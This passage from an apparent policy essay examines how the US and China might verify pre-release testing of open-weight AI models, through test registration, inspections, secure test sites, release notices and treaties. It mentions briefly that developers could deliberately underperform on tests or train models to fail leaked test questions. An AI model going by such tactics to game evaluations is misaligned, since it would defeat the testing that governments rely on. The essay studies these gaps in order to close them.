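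All of this happens after release. A government that finds a violation can then punish the developer or treat its next model with more suspicion, but it cannot get the weights back. Public weights make violations easier to detect, which may deter some developers, but they do not stop the first dangerous release.

#### The tests and their results

Before a model is released, a rival government has only the word of the developer or the developer's government that the tests took place. A developer could run them badly on purpose by giving the model too few attempts or poor tools. It could also hide an alarming result and release the model anyway.

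Medicine has a partial solution to the second problem. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI developers could likewise register their tests with both governments. But a dishonest developer could run a test privately first and register the official one only if it liked the result. The private test would be easier to hide than a clinical trial, which needs hundreds of patients, because it needs only computers that the developer already has.

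Inspectors could watch the official tests and examine the computer logs. They might also need to interview staff, who are the most likely source of information about an unofficial test. American and Chinese companies would each resist giving the other country's inspectors that kind of access.

A government may also have a good reason to keep a result secret. Announcing that a model is unusually helpful with pathogens would alert people who might misuse it, especially if a similar model were already public. The two governments could exchange such results privately, but then outsiders could not check that either was enforcing the rule.

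#### The model that nobody publishes

A developer that follows this rule withholds a dangerous model, which leaves no public files for the other government to examine. That government may still worry about who is using the model. China could forbid Moonshot to publish a model and then give it to its army, and the United States could do the same with an American model.

Nobody could rule out from a distance that a government was secretly keeping a model for its own use. Satellites can count missile silos, but the files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A large training run is easier to notice because it needs a big data centre and a lot of electricity, though neither shows what the model can do. A rule on publication could still reduce misuse by criminals, but it would be a mistake to present it as a limit on what either government can do with AI.

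#### Testing before the weights are out

The obvious way to close the gap is to let both governments test the model before release. British and American testers examined K3 in the days before its weights came out, so at least some cross-border testing before release is possible. For a full test, the testers would also need private access to the weights so they could fine-tune the model.

For most open models, handing over the weights early would do little harm, since the developer is about to give them to everyone. Early sharing is most harmful for the few models that the rule is meant to stop. When a model fails, the developer has to keep it private, but the rival government already has a copy of something both sides consider too dangerous to publish.

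To get around this, foreign experts could send their test to a secure site in the developer's country, where local staff would run it on machines without an internet connection and return only the scores. The experts would need some assurance that the staff had used the right model and had not copied the questions. Checking the hash and having their own people in the room could provide part of that assurance. A third country that both sides trusted could also host the site, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

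### Why either side might refuse

A limit on publishing model weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. The leading American laboratories sell access to closed models and would lose almost nothing. Chinese laboratories rely on open release to reach foreign customers who do not trust a Chinese service. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore expect Beijing to see American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They also point out that Washington would be asking China to restrict something that the American AI Action Plan encourages.

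Testing closed models as well would make the rule fairer but would not remove the imbalance, because a dangerous closed model could stay on sale with better safeguards, while an equally dangerous open one could not be released at all. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting the rule.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype. They later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Strong open models offer some protection against this, because the American government cannot take them away from Chinese defenders.

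In the same forum, Triolo suggests that Washington consider including China in programmes that give defenders access to the most powerful models. If Beijing held back dangerous open models in exchange, each side would give up something the other wants. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as calling such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep both this access and chip controls off the agenda, and they oppose trading chips for limits on open models.

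Both governments also have reason to protect their tests. A good hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, and a good biology test may show which steps the testers consider most dangerous. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to fail. A similar worry helped defeat a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the plan in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets.

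The two countries could compare their methods without exchanging models or secret test questions. Each would run its own tests on the same set of public models, such as K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and a few weaker ones, and share the scores. If both found the same models dangerous, each would have some reason to trust the other's verdict on a model it could not see. If they disagreed, their experts could look for the cause. Open weights help because both sides can be sure they are testing the same models.

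The tests might also become a trade barrier. A government could make foreign developers wait for months, or set a limit just below the level of a rival's new model. World trade rules forbid product standards that restrict trade more than necessary, but governments can invoke national security, and it is unclear whether a free download is a traded product. A deadline would help more. If testers had three weeks to object and had to report a score on a test agreed in advance, they would find it harder to block a model for commercial reasons, but three weeks might be too short to find an unfamiliar danger.

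#### Notice before release

The two governments could start with something easier than a limit by telling each other when a powerful open model is about to be released. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement about missiles in 1988. Each had to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The agreement did not limit launches, but it made either side less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

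A notice about a model could include the planned release date, the hash of the weights and the scores on the listed tests. Two weeks' warning would give software companies some time to fix flaws that the model could exploit. Developers would lose little, because many already announce their models in advance. Moonshot, for example, announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights.

China is currently better placed than the United States to give such notice. Under its draft export controls, the Chinese government could learn of new releases in advance, whereas the voluntary American review apparently leaves out open weights, so the US government might not learn of an American release until the developer announces it. The US government would have to start collecting this information before it could promise to share it with anyone else.

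### A working group, mutual recognition or a treaty

| Form of agreement | What it needs | What it could deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Technical working group | Experts whom both governments allow to speak freely, and a short list of shared concerns | Common definitions, comparable tests and people to call in an emergency |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Equivalent tests, testers whom both sides trust, and access to models before publication | One round of testing that both countries accept |
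| Treaty | Agreed limits, a way of checking them, and ratification | Binding limits, with penalties for breaking them |

A working group would be closest to existing arrangements. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to meet regularly and share methods for assessing and reducing a few technical dangers, including methods for making open models more secure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, under which each country would adopt the safeguards it thought sensible without making them conditional on the other's. Their model is a 2024 statement in which Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without either making the policy depend on the other's promise.

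Even a working group can fail if the wrong people attend. The United States sent technical experts to AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Holding the first session of the new dialogue within a round of trade talks risks the same problem. The meetings could still quickly produce something useful, such as a shared definition of a frontier model. Loke and Casper hope this kind of groundwork would lead to common standards for open models.

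Parallel action works best when each country would want the safeguard anyway. Regular contact can help if each is waiting for the other to act, but it can do little when a country gains by being the only one to publish model weights. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to pursue more ambitious agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities too. Beijing has little reason to accept limits that fall more heavily on China.

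Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the work. This takes a lot of trust, even between allies. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but for ordinary human medicines the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019. American and Chinese testers have no comparable history, and Washington does not yet require any test results for open models that Beijing could recognise. More realistically, each government could accept the other's measurements but decide for itself whether to allow a release. That would save some money, but the two countries might still treat the same model differently.

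Only a treaty could oblige both governments to stop a release that they would rather allow. It could also set a penalty large enough to cancel the advantage of publishing alone. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Trump has just rejected much weaker international rules. A treaty between two countries would also leave Mistral free to publish in France, so other countries would have to join.

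Agreements without inspections can also be dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards. A treaty on open weights would be easier to police in one respect, because everyone can see a forbidden release, but dangerous models kept secret would be as hard to find as the Soviet laboratories were.

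Coordination has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Negotiations take years, and testing delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. International agreements make entrenchment more likely, because a country has to persuade the others before it can correct a mistaken or outdated rule. A limit based on the hacking tests of 2024, for example, would already be out of date.

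Governments can reduce this drawback by writing the duty to test into the treaty and leaving the list of tests to a technical body. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can similarly tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new agreement. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, so each would probably insist on a veto. Either could then use its veto to keep an outdated test that its own developers' models passed.
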